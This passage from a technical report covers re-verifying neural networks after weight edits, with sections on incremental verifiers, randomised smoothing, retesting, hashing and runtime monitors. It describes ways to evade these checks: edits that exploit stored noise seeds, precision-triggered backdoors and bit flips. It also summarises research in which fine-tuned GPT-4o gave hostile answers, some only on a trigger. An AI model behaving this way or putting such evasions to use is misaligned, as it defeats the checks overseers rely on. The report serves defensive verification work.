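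Reusing the old proof can take longer than starting again when the old splits no longer suit the new weights. Suppose each of the five leaves in the four-ReLU example needed one more split after an edit. The verifier would compute five bounds for the old leaves and ten for the new ones, while a fresh run with better splits might need only nine. Pruning reduces this risk by removing the least useful splits. With neither pruning nor the new ranking, reusing the old tree on the 8-bit version of the wide CIFAR-10 network took a third longer than starting again.

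Reuse also saves little on easy properties. On the 16-bit version of the fully connected MNIST network, 83 properties had a speed-up below 1.2, and some took longer to verify than from scratch because storing the tree added time. IVAN verified all 83 in 16.27 seconds. One hard property on the same network took 75.54 seconds from scratch and 1.73 seconds with IVAN, which had cut the tree from 345 nodes to 28. Total running time depends mostly on the hard properties, so the slowdowns on easy ones add little to it.

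### Olive

IVAN selects which leaves to check but does not start with those most likely to contain a counterexample. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Olive, which uses the old run to estimate this likelihood for each case and checks the most likely cases first. One version of Olive always follows this order, while the other sometimes tries less likely cases because the old run may be a poor guide to the edited network.

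Olive was tested on 1,445 problems derived from 15 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with pruning and quantisation as the edits. It was clearly faster than IVAN when the edited network had a counterexample and about as fast when the property held. This is expected because a proof has to cover every case, whatever order the verifier takes them in.

The test problems favoured reuse. The researchers adjusted the radius of each robustness property until the old tree had many nodes, because a tree with a single node has no splits to reuse. Olive's average gains may therefore be smaller on an ordinary mix of properties.

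### Unchanged layers and stored ranges

If an edit changes only the later layers, a verifier can also reuse some of the old numerical bounds. The values entering the first edited layer depend only on the inputs and the unchanged layers before it, so their old ranges are still correct. When the repair of the two-input network changed an output weight, the ranges of ReLU(x₃) and ReLU(x₄) remained [0, 0.8] and [0, 1.6], and the verifier had to recalculate only the range of y.

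Wei and Liu used this for fine-tuning that changes only the last layer. Their verifier divides the input set into smaller regions and stores the range of values entering the last layer for each one. On the motion-prediction network, verification from scratch took an average of 11.40 seconds per update. Reusing the old regions reduced the average to 3.94 seconds, and reusing the stored ranges as well reduced it to 0.47 seconds. Adding interval weights reduced it to 0.12 seconds, nearly a hundred times faster than starting again. The share of the input set that the verifier could prove safe fell from 94.38% to 93.67%.

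When updates changed every layer, Wei and Liu could reuse the regions but not the stored ranges. The regions depend on the shape of the input set, not the weights, so an edit never makes them invalid. On an image classifier, reusing them cut the average time from 74.8 to 24.3 seconds. However, an edit can make the old regions too coarse for the verifier to prove much about them, so the method divides the input set again if the share proven safe drops noticeably.

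All of these updates were small gradient steps, so the tests do not show how well the old regions would work after a larger edit. When Wei and Liu made the weights change up to five times as fast, reusing the regions still saved about as much time.

Ugare and colleagues describe a related method by Cheng and Yan, which reuses earlier interval calculations for fully connected networks. Their method applies only to properties defined over the last linear layer of the updated network, so it is less general than one that verifies the network from input to output.

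Reusing stored ranges suits repairs to a single layer near the output, such as those Goldberger and colleagues made to the last layer of an ACAS Xu network. It does not help when the first layer is edited or the whole network is quantised. It also requires more trust than reusing a tree, because the verifier does not recompute the old ranges. The new proof could be wrong if a stored range was wrong, or if someone had secretly changed one of the supposedly unchanged layers. The owner should therefore compare those layers with the version the old run checked.

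### Conflicts that carry over without a check

Solvers for other logical problems often save time by storing combinations of assumptions that cannot all be true. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) adds this technique to Marabou. In this method, a conflict is a set of assumptions about ReLUs under which no violation of the property is possible. For example, in the original two-input network, "x₄ ≤ 0 and x₃ ≥ 0" is a conflict for the property y < 0.3.

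The verifier passes its stored conflicts to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a set of yes-or-no conditions can all be true at once. If the assumptions at a node include a whole conflict, the verifier abandons the node. If they include all but one part of a conflict, the remaining ReLU must have the opposite sign to the one in the conflict, so the verifier doesn't need to split on it.

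The verifier reuses an old conflict without rechecking it, so the conflict must still hold for the new query. Elsaleh and colleagues ensure this by requiring the new query to refine the old one, which means that both concern the same network and that the new query's input set and set of forbidden outputs each lie within the old ones. If no input in a set violates the property under certain assumptions, then no input in a subset does either. For example, a conflict found at a radius of 0.05 is valid at 0.025, but one found at 0.025 may fail at 0.05.

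Elsaleh and colleagues tested three tasks that produce many such queries. The first was to find the largest radius at which a network was robust for each of 1,000 MNIST images. Reusing conflicts made this search 1.35 times as fast on average and raised the number of images solved in time from 160 to 185. The second was to check safety conditions for a spacecraft docking controller by repeatedly dividing the input set. Reusing conflicts made this 1.92 times as fast, excluding the 189 of 680 queries that needed no division and so could not benefit. The third was to find a small set of pixels that is enough to determine a traffic-sign classifier's prediction. Reusing conflicts barely reduced the set's average size, from 849 pixels to 844.

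The method does not cover changed weights, because refinement requires the network to stay the same. In the repaired two-input network, for example, y < 0.3 holds, so each of the four leaves is a conflict. Rounding the weight −0.02 to zero makes the property false again. If the verifier kept the four old conflicts, the SAT solver would find that they exclude every case, and the verifier would report a proof without using the new weights. This would happen after any edit, since the conflicts from a finished proof always exclude every case.

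Conflict reuse can still help after an edit, once the verifier has found conflicts on the new network. An owner who needs new robustness radii for many inputs can reuse the conflicts found at each large radius when checking smaller ones. The verifier might also be able to find conflicts that hold for a range of weights, by treating the weights as extra inputs that vary within intervals. An edited network whose weights stay inside those intervals would then count as a refinement. Elsaleh and colleagues do not test this, and the looser bounds from interval weights would probably yield fewer conflicts.

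### Reuse after a deliberate attack

The speed tests of DeepInc, IVAN, Olive and Wei and Liu's method used random changes, rounding, pruning or small training steps, none of them chosen to break the property. DeepInc and IVAN are proven sound for any change of weights, so an attacker cannot get a false proof from either algorithm by editing the weights. But an attacker may be able to make reuse much slower than it was in these tests.

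Reordering the neurons would be a simple way to do this. It leaves the network's function unchanged, but the stored tree identifies each ReLU by its position, so the old splits would refer to different neurons. The splits would still cover every input, so a proof based on them would be correct, but they might be no better than splits chosen at random. The owner can avoid this by first matching the neurons with those of the original network. Rescaling a neuron doesn't cause this problem because it doesn't change the sign of the ReLU's input.

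If the owner suspects an attack on a proved property, it makes sense to look for a counterexample before renewing the proof. PGD is quick and needs nothing from the old run. If PGD finds none, searching in an order like Olive's should reach any remaining counterexample sooner than searching in an arbitrary order, provided the old run is still a reasonable guide. An attacker who knows the old proof might choose an edit that puts the counterexample in a leaf that seemed especially safe. Olive's second version, which also tries less likely cases, would probably handle such an edit better.

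DeepInc and IVAN also require the edited network to have the same layout as the original. An attacker who adds a neuron, as in the three-pixel backdoor, breaks this requirement. The old splits would still cover every input, because the neurons they split on still exist, but the verifier would have to treat the new neuron as undecided in every leaf.

Reusing a tree also depends on the first run having made good progress. If a complete verifier ran out of time on the original network, its tree may contain thousands of unsolved leaves, and a run on the edited network that starts from them is likely to run out of time too.

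## Checking again when the network is too large for a proof

Incremental verification starts from an earlier run that finished or nearly finished. Many large networks have no such run, so their owners need other evidence before and after an edit.

### How far complete verifiers reach

The number of weights is a poor guide to whether a verifier will succeed. These are the results of α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, on some of the benchmarks in the report by Ladner and colleagues:

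| Networks | Weights | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNets for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ResNet for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic-sign networks with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
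| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many weights as the larger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property of it. Some of those properties let a single pixel change, and others all 150,528 input values. When few input values can change, most ReLUs probably keep the same sign throughout X, so the verifier has few to split. The time limits also averaged 20 minutes per problem for VGG16, compared with 100 seconds for the ResNets and the transformers. The VGG16 result therefore shows that a verifier can handle a network of this size, but not that it could prove robustness at a useful radius around most photographs.

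The ResNet figures understate what the verifier can do, because the benchmarks leave out images that simple bounds can already prove robust. The traffic-sign networks are harder to verify. No tool in the competition proved any property of them, although α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples.

The vision transformers matter most here because language models use the same architecture. A transformer splits its input into parts. A step called attention computes how strongly each part should influence the others, then multiplies these strengths by values that also depend on the input. These products keep the problem nonlinear even when the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, so the verifier has to approximate them too.

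The competition's transformers were also unusually easy to analyse. They had two or three layers, a simplified form of normalisation and a clean accuracy of about 60%, and the radius was only 1/255. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems, but it gave 10 incorrect results on other benchmarks. False proofs could easily go unnoticed on this benchmark because it had excluded images for which PGD found a counterexample.

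One benchmark does concern language, and α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of its problems. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list. One such network recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. For each sentence, X is the smallest box that contains the lists for a set of generated rewordings. The proofs cover only the small classifier, so they remain correct if someone edits the language model, but the same sentences may then produce lists outside the boxes.

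*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses all of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. The method checks whether the predicted next token (a word or piece of a word) stays the same under small numerical changes to the model's internal representation of the text. For changes within a radius of 0.002, it certified 40% of 50 samples. However, the bounds include a safety multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 certified 54% but gave some false results, while 2.0 gave no known errors in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. These checks support the bounds but don't prove them.

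Faster verifiers alone would not settle the questions people most want answered about language models. Suppose the property is that a model never helps with a dangerous request. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible eight-token prompts. A proof that covers small numerical changes around one prompt covers almost none of them. The permitted set P is also hard to define, because no formula separates helpful answers from harmful ones. A second network could judge the answers, but the proof would then depend on that network judging them correctly.

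### Randomised smoothing

For large image classifiers, the main alternative to a verifier is randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of the input described earlier as a target for data poisoning. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the formula for its certified radius in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The proof holds for networks of any size and with any type of layer.

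If all other classes count as a single rival, the radius depends only on the noise level σ and on p, the winning class's true share of the votes:

r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

An attacker who shifts the input also shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it. Cohen and colleagues asked which network, among all those with the same p, would lose the most votes from the shift. The answer is one whose classes meet at a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. Even for that network, a shift of length d leaves the winning class with a share of

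Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

The class keeps its majority as long as d is below r. In the earlier example with σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, a shift of 0.2 leaves the winning class with at least 68% of the votes. Cohen and colleagues also proved that r is the largest radius one can guarantee from the vote shares alone.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from samples. It first uses a small batch of noisy copies to guess the most common class. It then uses a larger, separate batch to compute a lower bound on p that holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. Reusing the first batch could overestimate p, because the class may have come out on top there by luck. If the lower bound is not above one half, the method gives no certificate.

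The number of samples limits the radius, however robust the network is. If all 1,000 noisy copies get the same class, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is about 0.9931, and the radius is 2.46σ. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to 3.81σ.

The certificate also covers only the vote, so the deployed system has to run the network many times for each prediction. The noise lowers accuracy too. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues' best ImageNet classifier at a radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% and a clean accuracy of 67%. For their best classifier at a radius of 2, the figures were 19% and 57%.

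These radii are Euclidean distances, which are hard to compare with the L-infinity radii most verifiers use. Within a Euclidean radius of 1, an attacker can change one colour value across its full range, or a thousand values by 8/255 each. If the attacker changes all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture equally, each can change by less than 1/255. The corners of an L-infinity box of radius 8/255 around the picture are at a Euclidean distance of about 12, far beyond any of these certified radii.

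In the worked example with 101 inputs, raising the weight g from 0 to 0.03 let an attacker change the network's classification by moving all hundred z inputs by 0.2. At x₁ = 0.8 and σ = 0.25, smoothing would give a radius of about 0.80 before the edit and 0.69 after it, if the vote shares were known exactly. Both radii are correct, but neither covers the attack, which has a Euclidean length of 2. An owner who re-certified the network with smoothing would therefore see only a modest drop in the radius.

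### Reusing the samples after an edit

An edit to the network changes the votes, so the owner has to estimate p again. Certifying 500 images with 100,000 copies each takes 50 million runs of the network. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, reduce this work with a tool called IRS, which applies the idea of the carry-over rule to votes. If the old and new networks disagree on at most a fraction ζ of the noisy copies, the winning class loses at most ζ of its share. The new radius is therefore at least

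σ·Φ⁻¹(p − ζ)

where p is the lower bound from the old run, provided that p − ζ is above one half.

IRS saves time because a proportion near zero takes fewer samples to estimate than one near a half. Ugare and colleagues calculate that estimating a proportion to within 0.5 percentage points at 99% confidence takes 41,500 samples if the true value is 5%, but 216,900 if it is 50%. The proportion IRS estimates is how often the edited network disagrees with the original on noisy copies of an input, and common edits rarely change these predictions. After rounding to 8 bits, the average upper bound on disagreement was 0.9% for a CIFAR-10 network and 0.6% for an ImageNet network.

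IRS also stores the old network's predictions and the random seeds that generated the old noise. It can then measure disagreement by recreating the same noisy copies and running only the new network on them. This takes half the work of using fresh copies, which would have to be run through both networks.

Subtracting ζ reduces the radius only slightly when the vote is fairly close, but by much more when it is nearly unanimous. With σ = 1 and ζ = 1%, the radius falls from 1.28 to 1.23 if p is 90%, but from 3.09 to 2.29 if p is 99.9%. IRS therefore estimates p from scratch when the old lower bound is above a threshold, which Ugare and colleagues set at 99% for CIFAR-10 and 99.5% for ImageNet.

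Ugare and colleagues allowed a 0.1% chance that the old bound on p was wrong and another 0.1% chance that the bound on ζ was wrong. These chances add up, so the new certificate holds with at least 99.8% confidence. After a series of edits, an owner should compare the latest network directly with the original, as with weight tolerances, because each intermediate comparison would add another ζ and another chance of error.

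They measured the time needed to certify 500 images to the same average radius:

| Network rounded to 8 bits | Average radius | From scratch | With IRS | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | About 0.565 | 2.91 hours | 0.71 hours | 4.1 times |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.875 | 27.82 hours | 22.45 hours | 1.24 times |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.90 | 53.93 hours | 40.58 hours | 1.33 times |

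The largest saving was on the smaller images. IRS also helped more when σ was high, because the vote splits more evenly on noisier copies. It helped less after heavy pruning. With 20% of the weights removed, IRS was slower than a fresh run in two of the three ImageNet tests, at 0.87 times the speed. An owner who can run more than about 70% of the original number of samples would get a larger radius from a fresh run.

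All these edits were routine. If an edit is hostile, reusing the seeds creates a weakness, because the bound on ζ assumes that the edit does not depend on the stored noise. An attacker who knows the seeds could try to train a network that agrees with the old one on those noisy copies but differs elsewhere. The measured disagreement would then be close to zero, and the certificate could be false. Ugare and colleagues expect publishers to distribute this stored information with certified networks, which would make the seeds public. Someone who receives an edited network from an untrusted source should therefore draw fresh noise, even though this means running both networks on every copy.

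### Fine-tuning a language model

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and customers then often fine-tune those models for their own purposes. By 2023, Meta had released its Llama models openly, and OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on data of their choice. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the customer has no bad intentions and uses ordinary, harmless data, though the loss was smaller than with harmful data.

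Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the example answers more likely, and the same weights produce the model's refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning data contain few or no harmful requests, so the training does nothing to preserve those refusals. The developer ran its safety tests on the weights as they were before fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* points out that even a model with impeccable safety at the start may lose it through customisation.

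Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change unrelated behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave answers hostile to human interests about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

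In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, and the fine-tuned model did not become hostile, although the code was the same. The model that became hostile therefore seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the answers as well as from the code. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger, and it gave hostile answers only when the trigger was present.

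A developer who tested such a model only on programming would miss most of the change. It is more useful to give the old and new models the same prompts on many subjects, with the same settings and scoring. Fine-tuning a third copy on neutral data also helps separate the effect of the particular examples from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

### What re-testing can establish

Without a proof, the owner has to run the evaluations again and count the failures. If the edited model fails on a fraction q of some population of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 0.1% and n is 3,000, this chance is just under 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. More generally, the 95% upper bound after n trials with no failures is about 3/n.

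A failure rate of 0.1% may still be too high. A service that answers a million similar requests a day could fail up to a thousand times a day without contradicting the test.

The calculation is also valid only if the trials are independent. If the 3,000 prompts are 100 rewordings each of 30 requests, and the model treats all rewordings of a request alike, the test amounts to only 30 trials and the upper bound is 9.5%. The 450 error-free checks in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* have a milder form of this problem, because they come from 150 samples at three radii each. The upper bound on the error rate is about 0.7% for 450 independent trials but 2% for 150.

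Small changes in safety are hard to detect. Suppose the old model failed on 3 of 3,000 prompts and the new one fails on 6 different ones. The measured failure rate has doubled, but if the models were equally safe, the new one would still have at least six of the nine failures about a quarter of the time. If the old model had no failures and the new one had eight, chance would be a poor explanation, because two equally safe models would split eight failures that way only about 0.4% of the time.

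If a developer tests 20 edited versions and reports a 95% confidence bound for each, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can be as high as 64% when the tests are independent. A developer who adjusts a model until it passes the same 3,000 prompts also learns little about how it handles other prompts. Testing the final version on new prompts avoids this second problem.

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a model that answers a prompt safely once may give a harmful answer on another run. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 2% of the time, a single test will probably miss it. An attacker who submits it 100 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

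The bound of 0.1% does not apply to prompts that an attacker chooses. A model with a backdoor may never fail on ordinary prompts, so the bound is correct, yet anyone who knows the trigger can make the model fail. Randomised smoothing also relies on random samples, but it has a theorem that turns the vote into a guarantee for every input within the radius. No comparable theorem connects a language model's failure rate on ordinary prompts with its behaviour on the worst prompt.

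Testers can search deliberately for bad prompts, but as with PGD, an unsuccessful search does not rule them out. After an edit, it makes sense to start with the prompts that defeated the old model, since this is quick. But an edit can remove the old failures and create new ones nearby, as it did in the two-input network, so testers also need to repeat the search on the new model.

### When developers test again

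Some developers have set rules for when further training requires a new evaluation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 required a comprehensive assessment when a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute is a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies have since revised these documents.

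Those rules were about dangerous new capabilities, which tend to grow with the amount of training. They are less suited to the loss of refusals. Training on the 6,000 examples that changed GPT-4o's behaviour would have increased compute by far less than fourfold.

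## Detecting an edit and deciding what to check again

A rule that triggers a new evaluation only helps if the owner knows the network has changed. The owner has to compare the network in use with the one the verifier or tester checked, then work out which of the old results still apply.

### Hashes and signed files

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of bits called a hash, which is 256 bits long for the commonly used SHA-256. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct a second file with the same hash. An owner who stores the hash of the weights file with the proof can later recompute the hash and compare the two to confirm that the file is the one the verifier read.

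A hash mismatch doesn't show the size or effect of a change. Swapping two neurons and replacing the whole network both change the hash, so the owner also needs a trusted copy to find out which weights differ.

An attacker who can replace both the file and the stored hash would escape this check. To prevent this, the developer can digitally sign the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the key's holder approved this exact file. A valid signature does not show that the network is safe, because a developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data would still sign the backdoored network.

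Checking a model file's hash and signature does not detect changes made to the weights after loading. A Rowhammer attack changes only the copy of the weights in memory, so the file still passes both checks while the program computes with different weights.

To notice the change, the program has to keep checking the weights in memory. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a check used while training language models. The developers run several identical copies of a model and periodically compare hashes of their weights. This detects a fault in one copy, because its hash then differs from the others, but misses an error that reaches every copy, such as poisoned data.

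*Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes a check for intermediate results that a server stores and reuses across requests. The server hashes each block of results when storing it and again whenever reusing it. If the hashes differ, the server discards the block and recomputes it from the weights. The method assumes the weights are still correct.

Checking the weights at every use is safer than checking them on a schedule. If a program hashes its weights once an hour, a bit flip just after one check can affect almost an hour of predictions.

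### Error-correcting codes

Error-correcting memory stores check bits with the data. A standard code adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits, which is enough to correct any single flip and detect any two. An attacker can defeat it by flipping more than two bits in the same group. Stronger codes can correct more flips, but the number of check bits they need grows roughly in proportion.

*SANAI* avoids the extra memory by hiding the check bits in the low-order bits of weights in layers that tolerate small changes. It injects random bit flips into each layer to find the most fragile layers, then protects only the high-order bits of their weights. A secret key determines which weights share a group, so an attacker without the key cannot easily concentrate flips in one group.

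The search of Rakin and colleagues chose 500 flips that cut the accuracy of an unprotected ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to 10.1%. With the weights scattered this way, a code that could correct four errors per group restored accuracy to 94.9%. When neighbouring weights shared a group instead, the same flips put more errors in 22 groups than the code could correct, and accuracy stayed at 10.1%. The scheme failed on ResNet-18 for ImageNet, where accuracy was only 1.5% after correction, because it protected only 10% of the weights and the attack damaged others.

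The same paper describes a hardware checker that reads the weights on their way from memory to the processor. It adds 0.41% to the chip's area and 0.63% to its dynamic power, and does not slow the calculation. These figures come from a synthesised design, not a manufactured chip. The checker detected every single-bit flip in the tests, although its code appears to cover only 126 of the 128 bits in each block of 16 weights. It raises an alarm and leaves the correction to software.

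Hiding check bits in the weights is itself an edit. *SANAI* reports that accuracy hardly changes, but does not measure certified accuracy. An owner who wants a robustness proof should therefore add the check bits before verifying the network.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks for the effects of a changed weight rather than the change itself. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) records statistics of each layer's outputs, such as the share of values near zero, and compares them with a profile of the clean network. A classifier trained on clean and attacked runs then determines whether to raise an alarm.

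Detection depends heavily on which bit of a 32-bit floating-point weight has flipped:

| Flipped bit | Detection accuracy | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 95–98% | 2–3% | 1–2% |
| Sign | 90–93% | 5% | 5–7% |
| Fraction | 70–75% | 10–15% | 15–20% |

In a separate test, the monitor had an accuracy of 91.3% for single random flips. This is hard to reconcile with the table, which suggests an accuracy of about 80% because 23 of the 32 bits belong to the fraction. Detection was also weaker for some language models, at 74% for BERT-Large and 82% for a small Llama model.

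Even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem. If the monitor judges every input separately, a 3% rate means 30,000 false alarms for every million inputs to an undamaged network.

The full monitor increases running time by about 10%, energy use by less than 3% and chip area by less than 4%. Using only 20 of its counters reduces the delay to 6.3%, with a detection accuracy of 93.6%. But Rahaman and colleagues measured detection with a large classifier running in software and calculated the hardware overhead for a much smaller one. They do not show that the smaller classifier detects attacks as well.

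The monitor can also attempt a repair by resetting unusual weights to the average for their layer. This raised the accuracy of an attacked ResNet-18 from 0.1% to 67.4%, close to the original 69.8%. A Llama model recovered only from 22% to 27%, compared with 67.3% originally. In both cases, the repaired weights differ from the originals, so the old proof does not apply. Reloading a trusted copy of the original weights restores the network that the proof covers.

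Such a monitor cannot detect some edits from clean data alone. In the worked example with 101 inputs, raising g from 0 to 0.03 does not change any neuron's value on clean data. The statistics change only when someone supplies an input with non-zero z values, and that input may be the attack itself.

Faults can also occur in the calculation while every stored weight is correct, and hashing the weights would not reveal them. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) studies checksums for this case. The sum of a layer's results should equal its inputs multiplied by the column sums of its weights. If the two totals differ in exact integer arithmetic, a fault has occurred.

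### When the right weights compute a different function

A proof can fail to apply even if every bit of the weights is correct. Many verifiers analyse a network in exact arithmetic, but computers usually run it in floating point, which rounds after each operation, so the result depends on the number format and the order of the operations. In 32-bit floating point, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. Subtracting 2²⁴ before adding 1 gives the correct answer, 1.

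In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) say they were the first to show systematically that attackers can exploit this gap. They adjusted the brightness of images until a complete verifier could only just prove the network robust around them. They then looked for nearby images that the actual program misclassified because of rounding. They tried 64 starting images with each of five ways of running the same networks, and found such an image in 82 of the 320 cases.

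All five methods of running the network used the same weights, but a fast method of computing image filters accounted for 32 of the 82 failures and the most reliable method for only 8. The weights alone therefore do not determine the function that runs.

Those starting images were unusual because Jia and Rinard had adjusted them until the verifier could only just prove robustness. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports adversarial examples within the certified radius of unaltered test images. But Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched around ordinary test images for three normally trained networks and found no false certificates at the usual radii. The risk of a false certificate for a normally trained network therefore seems to depend on the network and the certification method.

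An attacker who can edit the weights can make the gap much larger. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and changed the output biases to cancel the addition. In exact arithmetic, this hardly changes the function. In 32-bit arithmetic, consecutive numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so a value of 0.02 disappears when the computer adds a million and then subtracts it.

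The edit lowered the network's accuracy from 98.40% to 98.33%. A certifier that assumes exact arithmetic still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. Murray's search found that at least 24 of these certificates were false. After a similar edit to a CIFAR-10 network, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of those issued.

Proving robustness at a slightly larger radius than the one claimed does not reliably protect against rounding errors. Jia and Rinard point out that even if an owner proves robustness at a radius of 0.1 and claims only 0.09999, an attacker can scale the scores to enlarge the rounding error. Murray instead calculates how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the neighbourhood, and requires the margin to cover that amount as well. This certifier rejected every certificate that the search had shown to be false and took only milliseconds per input. It certified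 fewer images, though the drop was small except on CIFAR-10. It covers only fully connected networks with simple activations such as ReLU.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that the way a network is run can act as a backdoor trigger. They added neurons whose sums depend on the precision or order of the calculation. One network was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another was 98.11% accurate when a graphics processor handled ten images at once, but 0.11% accurate when the same processor and software handled them one at a time.

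Szász and colleagues then tested ten combinations of verifier and settings, and none found either the precision backdoor or the hardest of the three backdoors based on the order of operations. The hardest one did not activate in any of the eight environments they tried, but they argue that a verifier should still find it, because it is hard to list every order that real systems use. Hashing the weights would not help, because the weights do not change.

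For a proof to apply to the running system, the verifier has to model these details or the owner has to keep them fixed:

- the number format of the weights and of every intermediate value
- the rounding rules, including the treatment of very small numbers
- the order of operations, which can depend on the software library, the processor and the number of inputs handled at once
- any processing of the input before it reaches the network

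According to Szász and colleagues, bound propagation is sound for the deployed network if it follows the exact order of operations, precision and rounding that the network uses. Fixing the order can make software slower and harder to build, as *TAO* (2025) notes of libraries with reproducible results. Integer arithmetic is an alternative, because integer sums do not depend on the order of addition as long as no number overflows. Giacobbe and colleagues' verifier models this arithmetic exactly.

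### A worked decision

Suppose a team wants to repair the ACAS Xu network that violates Property 8, the rule about advisories after "weak left". The team already has proofs that this network satisfies Properties 1, 3 and 4 and ten local robustness properties. All the figures below are invented.

The update contains 45 network files. The hashes of 44 match the stored ones, and the software and hardware are the same, so the proofs for those networks still apply. The remaining file has a valid signature and matches an approved change request. Two weights in its output layer are lower than in the trusted copy, one by 0.003 and the other by 0.001. Both affect only the score for "weak left".

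If nobody approved the change, the team should first restore the known version. An attacker's edit might preserve every property on the list and still cause harm elsewhere, so trying to prove it harmless would waste time. The team should save the altered weights for investigation and find out how the attacker gained access, because the same attack could work on the restored copy.

Property 1 limits the score for "clear of conflict", which has not changed, so its proof still applies. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, and Properties 3 and 4 require that this not be "clear of conflict". The values entering the output layer are never negative, so the edit can only lower the score for "weak left". That cannot make "clear of conflict" the lowest, so both properties still hold. The same reasoning preserves the four robustness properties for which "weak left" is already the chosen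 advisory. In the other six, "weak left" could now score lower than the correct advisory, so these six need to be checked again.

**Checking the tolerance.** Under the old bounds, the two values multiplied by the edited weights are at most 4 and 2. The score for "weak left" therefore falls by at most 4·0.003 + 2·0.001 = 0.014. Three of the six remaining robustness properties have recorded margins larger than this, so they still hold.

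**Reusing the old proof.** The team runs an incremental verifier on the last three robustness properties, which proves two and times out on the other. For Property 8, the verifier finds that the old counterexample no longer violates the rule, but it cannot decide whether other counterexamples exist.

**Run a complete verifier.** A fresh run with a longer limit proves the last robustness property but times out on Property 8. The results are now:

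| Property | Result | How the team settled it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds | Relevant score unchanged |
| 3 and 4 | Hold | Edit can only help |
| Four robustness properties | Hold | Edit can only help |
| Three robustness properties | Hold | Margin larger than the change |
| Two robustness properties | Hold | Incremental verification |
| One robustness property | Holds | New proof |
| 8 | Unresolved | Verifier timed out |

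A timeout is neither a proof nor a counterexample, so Property 8 stays unresolved even if the team also runs PGD and finds nothing.

The team could give the verifier more time or divide the input region into smaller parts. If the verifier proves Property 8 for most of the parts, the system could take its advisories for the rest from the original lookup table. The team would then have to check that switching between the network and the table is safe. The old network is known to violate Property 8, so keeping it is not a safe default. If the team releases the update before settling whether it satisfies Property 8, its safety records should list the property as unresolved.

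If the update had included a new software library, the team would have had to reconsider the proofs for all 45 networks, even those whose hashes matched.

### What the law requires

Legal rules on changes cover more than mathematical properties. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk AI system undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change made after release that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter the system's intended purpose. A change to the weights is therefore substantial only if it meets these conditions.

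Under Article 43, when a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications. A network that keeps training within its documented limits can therefore avoid a new assessment, but an unplanned repair may need one if it affects compliance.

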